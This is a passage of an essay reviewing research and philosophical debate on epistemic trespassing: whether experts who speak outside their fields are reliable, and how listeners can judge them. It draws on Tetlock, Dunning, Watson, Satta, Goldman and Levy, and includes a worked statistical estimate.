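For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 probability estimates over roughly two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They answered some questions about their own specialties and some about regions or topics they knew only casually. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Tetlock later checked the estimates against what happened.

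The experts forecast hardly any better inside their specialties than outside them. In both cases they clearly beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but did worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends forward. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did especially badly, and their long-range forecasts were even worse inside their specialties than outside.

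Tetlock's outsiders matched the specialists, but this does little to justify trespassing in fields like physics or surgery, where specialist knowledge clearly improves results. The specialists in his study forecast poorly, and their extra knowledge barely helped, so outsiders lost almost nothing by lacking it. The outsiders also followed world affairs for a living, so many were forecasting on subjects close to their own.

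### Whether experts notice the boundary

An expert who knew where her competence ended could avoid making judgments beyond it. One way to test whether people know the limits of their competence is to ask them about things that don't exist.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, used the term "overclaiming" for saying you know things that don't exist. In one study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including "annualized credit", were invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The same happened in biology, even after the researchers warned people that some terms were fake. In another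 study, taking an easy quiz about American cities made people feel knowledgeable about geography. They were then more likely than people who had taken a hard quiz, or none, to say they knew of invented places such as Cashmere, Oregon.

This work linked overclaiming to feeling like an expert, though reports of it sometimes say that experts overclaim. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who actually knew more about a topic overclaimed less. This effect was modest, and it was strongest among people who also thought of themselves as experts.

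Neither paper tested trespassers as such. In the 2015 studies, people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed in biology, so a chemist's confidence in chemistry might not make him claim to know medicine unless he felt he knew medicine too. A little study may be enough to produce that feeling. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) tested students before and after an introductory finance course. The students' claims to know invented financial terms rose by 56%, against 8% for students on another course, according to INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025). In a similar study of a course on psychology and law, the effect was still there two years later. The students had learned enough to guess what a plausible new term might mean, and they seem to have mistaken the guess for knowledge.

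In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) found that people's confidence in a new task rose sharply after only a few attempts, as they formed theories full of mistakes. Later attempts corrected the theories, and confidence leveled off for a while as skill caught up. These findings may describe trespassers better than studies of experts do, because an expert who has read a few dozen papers in another field is a beginner there. A trespasser who publishes opinions without testing them may not get the correction that later attempts gave the beginners.

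Experts have trouble seeing the gaps in their knowledge even in their own field. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall, but they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as the non-experts were in theirs. *Are experts overconfident?* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2023), a review, found that the answer depends on what researchers measure. Experts tend to give ranges too narrow to contain the truth, as almost everyone does, but in the few studies that asked them to compare themselves with their peers, they tended to rate themselves too low.

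### The Dunning–Kruger effect and its critics

Ballantyne attributes oblivious trespassing to the Dunning–Kruger effect. For their 1999 paper, Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell students on humor, grammar and logic and asked them how well they had done compared with other students. The bottom quarter scored on average around the 12th percentile but guessed that they were around the 62nd. The top quarter guessed too low. Kruger and Dunning attributed the poor performers' overestimates to their lack of knowledge.

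Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear even if good and bad students had equally little insight. If every student guessed "65th percentile", the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, would guess some 50 points too high, and the top quarter, whose average is about the 87th, would guess some 20 points too low. Luck exaggerates the pattern, because some students land in the bottom quarter after an unusually bad day, and their guesses reflect how they normally do. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski studied 929 people who had estimated their own intelligence and then taken a test, using methods designed to avoid these problems. They found almost no sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately than high scorers.

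Joyce Ehrlinger, Dunning and others had already answered part of this criticism in 2008, when they corrected for the unreliability of the tests and found that the effect shrank but did not disappear. In 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic studies with thousands of people. Their data best fitted a model in which low scorers were worse at telling whether each of their answers was right. So low scorers probably do have less insight into their performance on some tasks, but the famous graph makes the difference look much bigger than it is.

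Ballantyne's main point survives even if most of this criticism is right. In the example where everyone guesses "65th percentile", the worst students still greatly overestimate themselves and don't realize it. If trespassers are like them, many will fail to notice that they lack the competence they need. The criticism weakens the more specific claim that the least competent trespassers fail to notice this because of their incompetence.

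### Which of Ballantyne's claims hold up

The evidence best supports his claim that trespassers should not assume their skills have carried over. When the setting changes slightly, people can fail to see that something they already know is relevant. They also feel they understand a new subject too early for that feeling to be a reliable sign of competence.

He and Dunning add that skills are less likely to carry over the further trespassers stray from "home". Wineburg's historians fit this, but distance can be a poor guide. The statistics students' training helped them with a question about baseball, far from the classroom, because the problem had the structure they had learned to look for. So the LessWrong reviewer may be right about experts trained in statistics or research design, though probably not about chemists.

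Ballantyne may also underrate general habits of thinking. The historians who did not specialize in America learned a good deal from the Lexington documents just by asking who had written them and why, though they would presumably have learned more if they had known the period.

The evidence does not show that trespassers are usually so unreliable that they should give up confident answers altogether. Most of the experiments tested children and students, and Tetlock's large study of experts found that outsiders did about as well as specialists. An expert's disadvantage in a new field depends on how much the specialists there know. Specialists can know a great deal in medicine, but they seem to know very little in long-range political forecasting, where they should give up confident answers too.

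## When speaking outside one's field wrongs the listener, and when it is legitimate

Ballantyne's principle gives experts a reason to be less confident only if they recognize that they lack evidence or skill. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that an account of trespassing should also cover people who have no such doubts. Pauling, for example, never seems to have thought that medical specialists could judge vitamin C better than he could. Ballantyne can still criticize such a trespasser for judging without enough evidence or skill. But the same criticism could apply to a bus driver who believes in vitamin C, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with trespassing by experts in particular.

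DiPaolo sets four requirements for a better account:

1. It should explain what is wrong in the cases that made people worry about trespassing in the first place.
2. It should apply even to trespassers who do not acknowledge that they are trespassing.
3. Its explanation should depend on the fact that the trespasser is an expert.
4. It should explain why some kinds of trespassing are worse than others.

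His own answer is that trespassing is wrong because it abuses expert authority and neglects how vulnerable novices are. A novice can't check what an expert tells her, so she relies on the expert's standing. Watson explains that her trust is well placed while the expert keeps to his own subject, but she may not be able to tell when he has left it.

This answer fits the four requirements fairly well. Pauling's readers faced the same risk whether or not he had private doubts, and the bus driver has no expert authority to abuse. Trespassing is worse when listeners depend more on the speaker or have more to lose. A healthy person who takes vitamin C for a cold risks little, but a cancer patient who trusts it may give up a better treatment.

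An honest mistake can still be "abuse", though the word may seem too strong, because people can neglect others without meaning to. For example, a driver who never checks his mirrors for cyclists neglects them even if he means them no harm.

DiPaolo's account leaves out some of what worries Ballantyne. A chemist who decided that vitamin C cures cancer but told nobody would not be abusing his authority, but he would still be too confident. Experts therefore need separate standards for what they believe and what they tell people who depend on them.

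### The engineer at dinner and on television

Watson mentions a relative, perhaps an engineer or a physician, who regularly talks at length about politics. Watson agrees with DiPaolo that people don't usually find this alarming. An engineer who does this at dinner isn't asking his family to believe him because of his engineering expertise, and they probably know him too well to believe him for that reason anyway.

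Now suppose a television program invites the same engineer to explain why a bridge collapsed. He explains it well, then adds that the government's tariffs are ruining the country. He has the same evidence about tariffs as he had at dinner and is just as sure, so Ballantyne's principle gives him the same reason for doubt. On DiPaolo's account, the remark is worse on television because the viewers don't know him, the program has presented him as an expert, and he has just earned their trust by answering a question he was competent to answer.

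When an expert speaks outside his field, the size of the audience matters less than how much it depends on him. Television viewers with firm opinions about tariffs will probably not defer to an engineer. But a conversation at dinner can do harm. If a chemist's sister has cancer and asks him whether vitamin C could replace her chemotherapy, she may depend on his answer more than any of those viewers would.

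Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025, *Advocacy*) interviewed 47 climate scientists and climate communicators in the United States and Britain in 2018 about campaigning for climate policies. Some feared abusing their authority by speaking on subjects they had not mastered to people who couldn't tell that they hadn't. Several had tried to avoid this by stressing that they were speaking as citizens, but found that audiences still treated them as authorities. One pointed out that journalists interview you because you are a scientist, "not because you're a random citizen they pick off the street".

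These are impressions from the scientists, since the researchers did not question the scientists' audiences. The interviewees also did not agree that saying less was safer. Some thought a scientist who kept quiet about a danger was failing in a duty, and one had been accused of helping the other side by staying silent.

They also described an easily missed boundary between climate science and decisions about what to do. A climate scientist presents her findings to policymakers, who do nothing. She concludes that they haven't understood and explains the findings again. But the policymakers may have understood her and disagreed about what was worth doing, which climate science alone can't settle.

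### Expert witnesses

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes that when listeners might mistake an expert's remarks outside her field for expert testimony, she should tell them she is not speaking as an expert. He imagines a meteorologist who specializes in the composition of the atmosphere. A local news station interviews her about global warming and asks how it will affect marine life. She could answer, "This is outside my expertise, but I think..."

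Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, accepts that a disclaimer may be enough when experts speak outside their field on television, but argues that it is not enough in court. In US federal courts, ordinary witnesses testify about what they have perceived, while expert witnesses may testify from specialized knowledge if the judge finds them qualified. Satta argues that expert witnesses should never make claims outside their field that only a qualified expert could normally make, even with a disclaimer.

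His main example is the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV. In 1988, Weeks tried to escape while being moved between prisons, said he was "going to take somebody with him", and spat twice in a guard's face. The state prosecuted him for attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death, although nobody has ever caught HIV from being spat on.

At Weeks's trial, four people testified as "experts on HIV", three of them for the prosecution. An infectious-disease physician said that the chance of transmission by spitting was "low but certainly not zero". A psychologist with no medical training, who had spent time reading the literature, said most experts agreed that saliva had transmitted the virus in about ten cases. An orthopedic surgeon who had begun researching AIDS on her own also said there were documented cases. The defense's witness, a professor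 of internal medicine and microbiology who directed research on HIV, testified that nobody had ever shown transmission by saliva and that the virus found in saliva was inactive. The jury convicted Weeks, and three higher courts let the verdict stand. The Texas appeals court did so because the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who said saliva could transmit HIV.

Satta regards the psychologist as an egregious trespasser, the surgeon as a slightly less blatant one, and the infectious-disease physician as at most a subtle one. He thinks the judge should have barred the psychologist and the surgeon. It is hard to know how much harm those two did, because a jury that believed only the physician could still have decided that spitting might kill someone.

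Satta gives two reasons why a disclaimer would not solve the problem. First, after hours of testimony, jurors are more likely to remember that a witness was an expert than which of her statements she qualified. Second, under court rules, if a witness says she isn't an expert on something, the opposing lawyer should object and the judge should stop her. If the judge lets her continue, jurors who know the rules have reason to think her opinion counts as expert testimony. Satta adds moral reasons: a wrong verdict can ruin a life, jurors deserve help with a hard task, and testifying as an expert is a privilege.

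His second reason applies only to jurors who know the rules. His first is a guess about memory, and he cites no experiments on it. But if he is right, disclaimers may be weak on television too, and the climate scientists' experience suggests that they are. The Weeks trial also supports this a little, because the surgeon admitted in court that she had no formal training in infectious diseases, and the jury convicted anyway.

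Satta also thinks jurors can learn something when a lawyer calls a trespasser. Lawyers want convincing witnesses, so they would normally prefer an expert in the field. If a lawyer calls a psychologist to testify about a virus, it may be because no virologist would say the same thing. This fits the Weeks trial, where the claim that saliva had actually transmitted the virus came only from the two witnesses with no training in infectious diseases.

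DiPaolo notes that the further witnesses stray from their fields, the less reliable they tend to be and the easier it is to tell that they are trespassing. A brain surgeon testifying about bowel disease would know more than a psychologist would, but jurors might be less likely to question him. On his account, a trespass into a nearby field isn't always less serious than one into a distant field, since listeners may be more vulnerable to a mistake they can't anticipate.

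### Neighboring fields

In *Epistemic neighbors*, Watson argues that experts often cross into a nearby field without trespassing. He thinks Ballantyne treats fields too much like ranches in a Western, where the owner meets every stranger with a gun. Watson compares many fields to farms whose owners know one another and come over to help.

His main example is a hematologist, a specialist in blood diseases, who is in charge of a patient's care. A cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant. Transplant patients have to be well nourished, and this patient can't absorb nutrients properly or can't get enough food, so the hematologist rejects the transplant as likely to fail. The hematologist needs none of the three defences Ballantyne examines, because he knows medicine in general, some cancer medicine, and more about this patient's overall condition than the cancer specialist does.

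In Watson's view, an expert has authority in another field to the degree that her competence in her own field is also competence in the other. This can happen when one field lies inside the other or when the two overlap. A lawyer who helps write a hospital's policies can speak with authority about the legal definition of brain death, which those policies include, but she is trespassing if she recommends a ventilator setting.

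Authority sometimes extends a little beyond the overlap between two fields. Suppose a lung specialist thinks a pharmacist is wrong about a drug. If the point is fairly basic and the lung specialist understands how pharmacists reason, he may object, and the pharmacist should take him seriously. But if she then gives a reason based on more specialized knowledge, he should usually trust her.

It also helps if the experts are working on the same project. An architect and a plumber may know little about each other's work, but each can tell the other that part of a building plan is impossible.

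These are sensible conditions, but Watson disagrees with Ballantyne less than he suggests. Whether this patient should have a transplant is a hybridized question, and the hematologist has the evidence and skill to answer the part that decides it, so he may not be a trespasser under Ballantyne's own definition. They differ more clearly about experts whose competence outside their field is not yet known. Ballantyne would be suspicious of them at first, while Watson would welcome them.

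To support welcoming experts who speak outside their field, Watson cites studies in which teamwork in hospitals reduced medical errors by around 20%. But he also says that most team members speak only about their own subjects most of the time, so the improvement might come mainly from exchanges like a nutritionist talking about nutrition to a doctor who listens.

### Agreeing and dissenting

Watson's other main case is a family doctor who tells patients there is no evidence that vaccines cause autism. She isn't an expert in virology, epidemiology or public health, and being able to read the published studies wouldn't make her one. Watson argues that the doctor can still speak with authority because her training helps her understand the research and know whom to trust, and because the vast majority of experts in the neighboring fields say that vaccines are safe.

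This defense of the doctor is convincing, but it treats her more as relaying the experts' judgment than as making her own. Ballantyne already allows anyone to accept an answer on the word of the relevant experts, and Satta assumes that doing so isn't trespassing. If the doctor told patients that vaccines do cause autism, she would have the same training but would be relying on her own judgment against that of people who know more.

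The climate scientists drew a similar distinction. Some thought that scientific training let them discuss neighboring fields better than a layperson could, though less well than a specialist. But a scientist could be abusing her position if she rejected the consensus in a neighboring field without telling listeners that hers was a minority view.

Dissent needs more care partly because, as Levy and Varley argue, outsiders usually lack the know-how to judge how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking specialists' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously and being suitably cautious about disagreeing, not simply accepting what specialists say.

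A newcomer to cancer research might find two published papers that contradict the textbooks. An experienced researcher might know that the first came from a laboratory whose results nobody could repeat, and that researchers had begun to worry about the second. Even a newcomer who is excellent at statistics could give the papers equal weight.

If this is right, Watson's family doctor is in a much better position than Pauling was, because she has spent years learning which medical sources to trust. But the requirement is so demanding that anyone who met it would almost be an insider. An outsider might do better to rely on specialists' know-how by asking several of them what is wrong with her idea before she publishes it.

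Listeners can also consult several experts. Watson recommends that a novice form a "council of trust", a group of experts from different but neighboring fields who are free to disagree. He imagines someone hearing in 1999 about Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. A medical researcher could have told her that it was only one study. An immunologist could have added that Wakefield was a gastroenterologist and that his argument was against the combined vaccine, not against vaccination.

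That would have been good advice, but the paper's worst problem was fraud, and an immunologist who committed the same fraud could have misled just as many people. Watson also admits that a council has limits. People may choose advisers who share their biases, a very isolated specialty may have no neighboring fields to consult, and during a new epidemic the experts themselves may not know the answers. *No Trespassing!* goes further and argues that laypeople who try to judge between experts are doing something close to trespassing themselves.

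### Who draws the boundaries

Ballantyne says the kind of trespassing he describes is easy to recognize. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, disagrees, citing one of Ballantyne's own examples, Richard Dawkins. Dawkins trained as a biologist, but religion has been his main subject for at least a decade, so Smith thinks he may now count as a scholar of religion.

Ballantyne answers that experts in the philosophy of religion, including atheists, say Dawkins attacks weak versions of their arguments. Smith asks whether Ballantyne polled them, and why philosophers should be the authorities on religion when clergy, sociologists and anthropologists study it too. Several readers told Smith that many scholars of religious studies consider philosophers of religion trespassers.

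A decade of work doesn't settle the matter in Dawkins's favor, since Pauling promoted vitamin C for longer than that. It is more useful to consider his questions separately. Dawkins could be an expert on whether evolution can explain why living things look designed, which is a question in his home field. He could still be a trespasser on whether a particular philosophical argument for God fails, or whether religion makes societies more violent. The complaints of atheist philosophers also deserve some weight, because they share his conclusion and have less reason to defend the arguments he attacks.

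Smith worries more that experts certify one another. In chemistry, he says, this does little harm, because real experts can reliably make things happen with chemicals and cranks can't. Objective tests are harder to find in literature, religion or philosophy. A group could then claim a subject, promote its own members and dismiss every critic as an outsider. Smith calls this "epistemic squatting" and accuses string theorists in physics and the "freshwater" school in economics of it, though many people in those fields would object.

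In a dispute about breast screening in Canada, each side could plausibly accuse the other of trespassing. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* uses the idea of trespassing to criticize the people who wrote the country's guidelines. Kidney specialists chaired the panel in 2011 and 2018, and the teams included no breast surgeon, radiologist or oncologist. Breast cancer specialists contributed mainly through an emailed form. Leaving them out seems unwise, because a radiologist can tell whether the images in a screening trial were good enough. But judging whether screening saves lives also takes statistics, and a kidney specialist may know more about weighing trials than a breast surgeon does. Radiologists also have a professional interest in screening.

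Boundary disputes like this don't mean that nobody is competent. Watson (2025), in *Fake Authority Country*, argues that even when non-experts can't tell responsible experts from those who act irresponsibly in their own fields, the responsible ones have a kind of authority that doesn't depend on non-experts recognizing it. So a group could be wrong about who its experts are, as Smith fears, and a critic could be a real trespasser even if his accusers have selfish motives. But this doesn't help a novice decide whom to believe. Squatters may also wrong listeners in much the way DiPaolo describes, because they use authority that their knowledge doesn't justify.

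### What outsiders contribute

*Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some important scientific discoveries would not have happened without trespassers who changed how people approached a problem. It also points out that a strict ban on trespassing would call into question the methods of interdisciplinary fields, which rely on experts from several subjects. Smith's examples of successful outsiders include John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on economics, and W.S. Gosset, a brewer who contributed to statistics.

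The physicist Erwin Schrödinger may be the best-known example. In *What Is Life?*, the 1944 book on biology that Ballantyne quotes, he suggested that genes might be irregular crystals carrying a kind of code. The book influenced Francis Crick, a physicist who later helped discover the structure of DNA, though some biologists have questioned its originality and accuracy. But Schrödinger warned readers in the preface that some of his knowledge was second-hand and incomplete, and biologists could test his ideas before anyone relied on them. DiPaolo would have much less reason to object to the book than to Pauling's advice to the public.

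Stories like these can't show how often outsiders succeed, because people forget the mathematicians who, unlike von Neumann, had bad ideas about economics. Watson gives a rough figure from the drug company Eli Lilly, which posted 21 problems online that its own chemists couldn't solve. Outsiders solved just over a third of them. One solver was a lawyer, though his work on chemical patents gave him a useful background. In a study that Smith quotes, researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear more comfortable. Each group had more novel ideas for the other groups than for itself.

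A novel idea can still be bad, and the Eli Lilly scheme worked because specialists could examine each proposal and reject those that failed. They judged the solution and could ignore the sender's reputation. Outsiders who propose solutions for specialists to check can be very useful even if they are usually wrong.

An outsider who takes a disagreement to the public is harder to judge. Smith's best example is Zeynep Tufekci. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, she argued that people should wear masks, although the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization were advising otherwise. Both later changed their guidance. Smith thinks she and others like her probably saved many lives, and that specialists may be slow to challenge a consensus because of social pressure from colleagues. But he acknowledges that other outsiders played down the virus and spread false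 claims about vaccines. At the time, many listeners had no good way to tell these outsiders from those like Tufekci.

### Where they agree and disagree

Most of these writers would let experts ask questions about other fields, offer ideas for specialists to test, and pass on what specialists agree on. Satta's rule is stricter, but he limits it to courts. The writers also agree about the worst cases, such as a psychologist who gives false testimony about a virus at a criminal trial.

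Ballantyne, Watson and Smith disagree mainly about who has to justify themselves. Ballantyne asks the outsider to show that her case is an exception. Watson wants neighboring experts to share that burden, and Smith wants specialists to first show that they deserve their authority. The answer probably depends on the field, since it is reasonable to demand more from outsiders, and less from specialists, the more successful predictions or treatments the specialists can point to.

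Smith is also much more favorable than Levy and Varley toward outsiders who publicly reject a consensus. He thinks an occasional outsider like Tufekci may be worth a number of cranks, while they doubt that most outsiders know enough about a field to dissent from it responsibly. Nobody has measured how often such outsiders are right, or how much harm the others do. Without that evidence, DiPaolo's concern for novices is a reason to take a disputed idea to specialists first, and to go public only if there is good reason to think that the specialists won't listen and that waiting would be dangerous.

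## What a record in one field tells a listener about another

When two experts contradict each other, a listener may have to vote, take a drug or reach a verdict long before she could learn enough to judge the question herself. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether she can reasonably trust one expert more than the other while remaining a novice. He compares her to a juror who hears two witnesses describe a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

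### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman suggests that a novice look at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, third parties' assessments of their competence (including degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she may notice that one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this is some sign of greater expertise, though he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression.

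Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. A novice who is 50% sure of the claim should become 80% sure when she learns that he accepts it. If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, she should become about 94% sure. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, she should stay at 80%. Goldman shows that she should also stay at 80% if the second expert follows the first only some of the time, provided he is just as likely to do so when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the greater number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the independence requirement is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption.

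An expert's interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can find out who paid for a study without knowing any pharmacology, but she will have trouble spotting a bias that a whole field shares.

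Goldman thinks past records may be the best evidence a novice has for judging experts. A novice can't predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell that it works again. Experts who have proved themselves this way can vouch for others, such as the people they have trained.

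A listener deciding in 1985 whether to trust Linus Pauling or Charles Moertel, who ran the Mayo Clinic's trials of vitamin C for cancer, could have used most of Goldman's tests. Other cancer specialists mostly sided with Moertel, and vitamin manufacturers had helped pay for Pauling's campaign. But Pauling's two Nobel Prizes would have misled her unless she checked what they were for, which was chemistry and peace. Goldman's test of track records covers only questions in the disputed field, so his tests offer no way to weigh a record in another field.

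### Levy's reply

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy accepts that these are the right tests and thinks people already use them. But he doubts that a novice who really doesn't know whom to trust can apply them well enough to find out.

Climate contrarians often admit that they are outnumbered but attribute the majority view to groupthink. To assess this charge, a novice would have to know how much scientists should rely on one another. A biologist is right to accept the theory of evolution partly on trust, and to ignore some lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. The healthy amount of such reliance varies by field, and only an insider can judge it.

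Credentials are no easier to go by, because lasting disputes usually have well-qualified people on both sides. Opponents of COVID vaccines like to cite Robert Malone, who did pioneering research on mRNA vaccines. Croce and Marsili say that, in their experience, people who repeat debunked claims about the vaccines often defend those claims by pointing to people like him.

Even an expert's record can be hard to judge. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that she needed them. Experts also disagree about past events. By one estimate, the 2008 recession led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD countries, yet other research finds that overall death rates tend to fall during recessions.

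Levy concludes that a novice who applies Goldman's tests to a lasting dispute is doing something very like trespassing, because she is judging matters beyond her competence. If experts do this badly outside their own fields, she is unlikely to do it better. She cannot even decide whether a speaker has trespassed without judging where one field ends and which skills carry over into the next.

Levy thinks that in practice people extend the trust they already have, for instance from a university to someone who teaches there. People who trust unreliable sources do this just as carefully, and end up trusting more unreliable sources. He advises people to "trust well" but admits that this may not be very useful advice. He puts more hope in changing institutions so that reliable sources become easier to recognize.

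A defender of Goldman has a good answer to part of Levy's argument. Levy grants in a footnote that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, because a novice can start from what both experts accept. Pauling and Moertel, for example, both accepted that vitamin C should be tested in a controlled trial, and by 1985 Moertel had run two. Levy also says that if a track record could settle a dispute, it would already have done so. This may be true of lasting disputes, but those are the ones that easy checks have failed to settle. People settle many other questions about whom to trust with easy checks, such as seeing whether the air conditioner works. Goldman's eclipse example also shows how trust can begin without depending on earlier trust.

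Levy's objection is much stronger where nobody can see the result. In his chapter *Experts*, Grundmann argues that records of prediction are little use in history, politics or philosophy. He would have laypeople start by trusting science as an institution and then rely on agreement among scientists. This helps with questions about vaccines, but not with personal decisions such as whether to leave a husband.

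### From a record to an estimate

Suppose a listener knows how good someone is in field A but knows nothing about that person's skill in field B. If both skills are measured in standard deviations from the average, the best linear estimate of the person's skill in B is their skill in A multiplied by r, the correlation between the two skills.

To see why, suppose the listener estimates everyone's skill in B by multiplying their skill in A by some number k. The average squared error across the population is 1 − 2kr + k², which is smallest when k = r.

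Suppose a chemist is 3 standard deviations above average in chemistry, and the correlation between skill in chemistry and skill in medicine is 0.3. The best estimate of his skill in medicine is then 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 standard deviations above average. He is a better person to ask about a drug than a random stranger, whose expected skill is 0, but a worse one than a medical specialist at 2.5. If the skills follow a bell curve, he has about a three in four chance of knowing more medicine than the stranger and about a one in twenty chance of knowing at least as much as the specialist.

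The answer depends heavily on r:

| Correlation between the fields (r) | Best estimate of the chemist's skill in medicine | Chance that he matches the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | under 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 68% |

The correlation would have to be about 0.83 for the chemist to be as good a choice as the specialist. Spearman found a lower correlation, 0.70, between schoolchildren's marks in classics and mathematics, even though the children had taken lessons in both subjects.

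A listener who assumes that a brilliant chemist is equally brilliant at medicine is treating ability in the two fields as perfectly correlated. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe a similar mistake in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. When people hear that Julie could read fluently at age four and have to guess her college grades, most guess grades about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to college grades, so a better guess would be much closer to the average.

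The listener also has to infer the chemist's skill from his record, which is partly luck. If records in chemistry have a correlation of 0.8 with skill in chemistry, and are related to medicine only through that skill, then a record of 3 supports an estimate of 0.8 × 0.3 × 3, or about 0.7.

Luck can mislead people even when every record is public and accurate. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Scientists who used both their own tosses and the opinions of colleagues with the best records so far ended up less accurate, on average, than scientists who used only their own tosses. Their community was also worse at recognizing its most accurate members. Some scientists had been lucky early on and others copied them, which made everyone's opinions so similar that it was hard to tell them apart by their records. Accuracy improved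 greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone. The simulation covers only one field and includes no lay listeners, but it is a good reason to discount a short record even before asking whether it carries over to another field.

### Compared with whom?

In the example, 0 is the average member of the public. If the average doctor is at 2 on the same scale, it could be fair to say that a chemist at 0.9 knows more medicine than most people but less than almost any doctor.

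The group being compared also affects how useful a record is for choosing between its members. Prizewinning chemists all have excellent records in chemistry, so small differences between those records are very weak evidence of which chemist knows the most medicine.

The way a group is selected can even reverse the relationship between two traits. Suppose a television program invites guests to discuss medicine if they are either famous or well informed about it. An unknown guest must have been invited for her knowledge, while a famous guest may know nothing about the subject. The most famous guests may therefore know the least medicine, even if famous people in the general population know slightly more of it than others.

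A listener should also consider who else she could ask. If she can reach a specialist, the chemist's record hardly matters, but she may not be sure that the specialist is real. Suppose a stranger who claims to be a specialist is either a real one, at 2.5, or an impostor who knows no more than the average person, at 0. The stranger is then a better choice, on average, than the chemist, whose expected level is 0.9, if the chance that he is real is above 36%, since 0.36 × 2.5 = 0.9. If impostors are worse than the average person, at −1, because they believe a lot of quack medicine, that chance has to be above about 54%. A record from another field is therefore most useful where real specialists are rare or hard to recognize.

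All these figures describe skill in a whole field, but a listener usually wants an answer to one question. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) points out that a person's authority on a question depends on how well founded her belief about that question is, whereas her expertise in the field does not. A chemist who has spent two years studying one drug might deserve more trust about it than his figure of 0.9 suggests, and a specialist who has never looked into that drug might deserve less than her 2.5 suggests.

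### Fields without an agreed test

To measure r, the correlation between performance in two fields, researchers need scores in both fields for the same people. They could test a group of mathematicians on mathematics, but they have no agreed way to score the advice those mathematicians give about marriage, so they can't calculate r for those two fields.

Researchers could ask people to rate the advice instead, but raters who are impressed by mathematicians might give higher ratings to those with greater mathematical reputations even if their advice is no better. Researchers could also use a value of r from fields that do have tests, but they would then be assuming that marriage is like those fields in the relevant way, which is what they wanted to find out.

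A listener can still ask whether anyone could have learned to do the task well. Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions were very good. They expected to disagree, but in 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must offer reliable signs of what is going on or what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

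Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers worked out which signs the nurses were using, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So a nurse with excellent instincts about adults could be badly wrong about babies.

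Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information could reliably predict a stock's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters fail it too. Kahneman and Klein ask how anyone could have predicted the twentieth century if its course depended on whether the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male or female.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. One doctor in the early twentieth century often correctly predicted that a patient would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was probably spreading the disease himself.

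A single profession can meet the conditions in some tasks and not in others. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud. An expert can't distinguish these tasks by how sure he feels, since people often feel sure because their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking instead at how predictable the subject is and what chance the person has had to learn it.

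These conditions apply to both outsiders and the specialists in field B. Mizrahi claims in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance. This seems too sweeping, given the case of the nurses. Where it is true, the listener has less reason to prefer the specialist, but no more reason to believe the outsider.

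### Are there moral experts?

Moral advice is the hardest case, because people disagree about whether anyone is a moral expert. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have advantages over other people because they are trained in argument, understand moral concepts and theories, and can spend all day thinking about what is right.

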